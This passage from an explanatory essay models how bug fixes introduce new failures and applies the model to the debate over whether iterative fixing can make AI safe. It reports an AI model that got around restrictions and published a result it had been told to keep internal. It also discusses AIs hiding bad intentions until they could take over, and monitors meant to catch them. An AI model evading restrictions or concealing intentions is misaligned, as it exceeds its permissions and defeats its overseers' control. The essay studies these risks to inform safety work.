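| Fix everything the strongest search finds | 2,000 | 209 | 439 |
| Fix only the severe failures the strongest search finds | 32 | 209 | 231 |

Each fix removes one failure and introduces another, so the number of failures never changes. Fixing a severe failure removes 20 units of harm and adds about 2, while fixing a minor one removes only 1 and adds about 2. The last plan therefore leaves the least harm, and it takes only 32 fixes. Minor fixes would reduce harm only if the introduction ratio fell below about 0.49.

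The last plan, fixing only severe failures, also works wherever the true ratio lies in the range. At a ratio of 1.14, fixing every failure would never end. But a failure leads to new ones only if someone fixes it, so under this plan only new severe failures lead to more fixes. Each fix introduces about 0.05 of them. That estimate is based on just three severe failures, but even if the true figure were nine, the ratio for severe failures would be 0.15.

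### Choosing

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole range is below one under the strongest search, and patching brings the remaining harm to an acceptable level | Continue |
| The ratio is below one, but new features bring in more failures than the team can handle | Slow releases |
| One recent change added more harm than it removed, and little depends on it yet | Revert that change |
| The whole range is above one, or the ratio keeps rising despite efforts to lower it | Redesign the part responsible |
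| The range includes one | Make only the fixes that clearly reduce harm, and measure again after a set number of them |

The last row applies to the hospital program as a whole, so the team starts with the severe failures. It also has reason to slow releases. New features cause eight failures a month, and at a ratio of 0.9, fixing them all would take 80 fixes a month, more than the team can make. Releasing half as many features would cut that to 40.

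One of the 60 fixes had introduced nine failures. Reverting it removes all nine and brings back one, so the team also reverts this fix after checking that no later change relies on it.

The team finds a case for a redesign when it splits its figures by part of the program. Fifteen of the 60 fixes were to the dose calculator, and they introduced 36 of the 54 failures, a ratio of 2.4 (still 1.9 without the fix that introduced nine). The other 45 fixes introduced 18, a ratio of 0.40. The overall range included one because the overall ratio averaged two very different parts.

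A redesign has its own side effects, which the team also has to estimate. If a new dose calculator started with 60 failures and had an introduction ratio of 0.4, the team would finish after about 100 fixes, but it would probably never finish patching the old one. Until the new one is ready, severe failures in the old one are still worth fixing, because each such fix removes 20 units and adds about 5.5. Outside the dose calculator, the introduction ratio is about 0.44, just low enough for minor fixes to help, though 45 fixes are too few to be sure.

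This assumes side effects mostly stay in the part where the fix was made. Picking the worst part after seeing the data also tends to exaggerate how bad it is, so the team should check older records before it pays for a redesign.

### Signs that mislead

A drop in reports may only mean less testing. If monthly reports fall from 40 to 24 while testing falls from 400 hours to 160, testers are finding more failures per hour.

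The number of failures can also fall while harm rises, as in the earlier example with severity weights, so a team should track both.

Changing how fixes or failures are counted can lower the ratio without making the software any better. The team's 48 new failures in 200 fixes gave a ratio of 0.24. If the team started recording each fix as two commits, the same work would give 0.12. If it grouped the 48 failures under 16 "underlying problems", the ratio would be 0.08, even if each failure still needed its own fix. A team that changes its counting rules should count at least one period both ways. Teams also shouldn't exclude a very bad fix as a special case. Dropping the fix that introduced nine failures lowers the hospital program's ratio from 0.90 to 0.76, but the team may well make another fix like it.

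Incentives can cause the same problem. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, so it fails silently and customers are no better off.

### Failures that allow no repair

So far, every failure that people find can be fixed. Now let *q* be the chance that a failure does irreversible damage when it surfaces. A converging loop that starts with *N* failures has *N*/(1 − *m*) in total on average. All of them are recoverable with probability of about (1 − *q*) raised to that power, so when *q* is small, the chance of at least one irrecoverable failure is roughly

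1 − e^(−*qN*/(1−*m*))

If patching starts with 1,000 failures (*N* = 1,000), each fix causes 0.5 new failures on average (*m* = 0.5), and each failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being beyond repair (*q* = 0.0001), about 2,000 failures will occur in total. The chance that at least one of them is beyond repair is about 18 percent, so a loop can converge and still be too dangerous to run.

Better fixes help only a little. Even if they had no side effects, the original 1,000 failures would still carry a 9.5 percent risk. Making failures surface where they can't do lasting damage helps more. If 90 percent of the 2,000 surfaced in a safe test environment, the risk would fall to about 2 percent. The formula leaves out failures that the search misses but that occur in use, so the true risk may be higher.

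Past success is weak evidence that *q* is small enough. Suppose 2,000 failures have surfaced and none was irrecoverable. *q* could still be as high as 0.0015, since a project with that value would get through 2,000 failures without an irrecoverable one about 5 percent of the time. If *q* were that high, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one irrecoverable failure in the next 2,000.

Sometimes a fix causes a failure that cannot be repaired. In 1982 the batteries of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars, were losing capacity, so engineers sent it new instructions for managing them. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts that the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. According to Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking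 1975 Mission*, one of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna. Engineers tried for four months to regain contact, then ended a mission they had expected to run through 1994.

A team should therefore apply much stricter tests to any fix that could affect its ability to make repairs, and keep a second, independent way to make them. After the first receiver failed, one more mistake could have ended the mission, though the failure had seemed tolerable because the second receiver still worked.

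### The dispute over iteration in AI

People who disagree about whether repeated fixing can make AI safe mostly disagree about the detection probability and *q*, not the effective ratio.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* disputes the detection probability. In one example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works as intended, but nobody thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of how well it generates power wouldn't reveal the problem. Another is leaded petrol, whose harm would have shown up only in a large-scale test lasting decades. Wentworth also expects training based on human approval to fix some problems at first but make the rest harder to see.

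Yudkowsky disputes both quantities. *Security mindset*, a short summary of his two dialogues on the *security mindset*, the habits of thought needed to build systems that withstand attack, says one of their main ideas is that this takes more than a talent for spotting many flaws. In the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert explains that people building a simple system can look up how others protect theirs, but people building a very new kind of system can't. For such a system, a list of patched flaws is poor evidence about flaws nobody has thought of.

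Yudkowsky's argument about *q* is that an AI more capable than people could do fatal damage the first time something goes badly wrong. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says he expects people could solve the problem "with unlimited time and unlimited retries", so he accepts that the loop would converge if *q* were zero. He also doubts that developers can measure *q* in advance, because they can experiment safely only on systems too weak to be fatal. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

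AI developers think they can keep *q* small by moving in steps. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but within limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

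The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He rejects a pause but wants slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued that current models can teach developers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good work will be enough.

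Slowing down gives developers time to find and fix failures before more capable systems raise *q*, but it doesn't lower *q* by itself. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has delayed a training run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. The 14-day wait, if kept up, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown.

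OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a good example of step-by-step deployment. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can stop a session. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the next several weeks.

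This is good evidence that developers can find and fix unforeseen failures while the damage is still small. But replaying known incidents can't measure how well the monitor detects new kinds of failure, and a few harmless incidents provide almost no information about *q*. One incident was minor but irreversible. The model published a result that it had been told to share only inside the company, and by the time OpenAI withdrew it, outsiders had seen it and used it in their own work.

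The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a more general argument in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. AI capabilities have grown continuously, so he expects many failures of increasing size well before one that could kill everyone. If so, *q* stays near zero for a long time, and these earlier failures give warning before it rises. Yudkowsky replied that even with continuous progress, people must generalise from failures they can learn from to failures that would kill them.

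Another commenter described how the warnings could stop. Suppose AIs above some level of capability can reliably hide bad intentions, but could succeed in taking over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study bad intentions only in weaker systems, and their methods would have to work across the whole gap between the two levels. In the model, this would mean that the detection probability falls to zero before *q* becomes large. Barak thinks it unlikely that AIs would hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks.

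Some people hold a position in between. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that some failures might allow no second try, but points out that people can still learn from smaller ones. The moon landing worked the first time because engineers had learned enough in similar, safer conditions. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* looks for a way to iterate carefully from an AI that mostly accepts correction to one that fully does, though its author thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

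Barak's argument is stronger than one based only on a record of harmless failures, because a steady rise in severity would be a useful warning. But it depends on dangerous systems failing in much the same ways as weaker ones, and measuring the effective ratio cannot show whether they will.

### Lowering the ratio at its source

A fix can target a whole class of failures instead of one. OpenAI found that its model became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and training the model to retain them helped it stay aligned for longer. As shown earlier, a fix that removes several failures at once lowers the ratio, but only while the remaining failures share a cause. A broad change also has more chances to break something that relied on the old behaviour.

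A smaller fix has fewer chances to go wrong. If failures arise in proportion to the lines changed, as in Williams's model, making the average fix to the hospital's dose calculator a third as long would lower the ratio from 2.4 to 0.8. Small changes are also easier to review and revert, but they aren't always safe. *The cost of design iteration in software engineering* gives the example of a single missing check that brought down large parts of Google's cloud service in June 2025. A fix that is too small may also treat only the symptom, as Brooks warned.

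A simpler structure limits how far side effects can spread. Suppose a fix to one component has a 1 percent chance of breaking each component that depends on it. The fix introduces 0.6 failures on average if there are 60 dependents, and 0.15 if there are 15. But simplifying a program is a large change with its own side effects, so it is worth doing only if many fixes are still to come. Simplifying a trained model is also much harder, because one update can affect almost any behaviour.

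A team can prove that a program has a limited property, such as never ordering more than the maximum dose in the hospital's table. If a computer rechecks the proof after every change, the team can reject before release any fix that breaks the property. If such proofs ruled out a third of new failures, a ratio of 0.9 would fall to 0.6.

A proof establishes only what it states, and only if its assumptions hold. The dose proof would hold even if the table were wrong. Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Mars Observer, a spacecraft NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during its eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the relevant physics very well, but no test on Earth had reproduced those eleven months.
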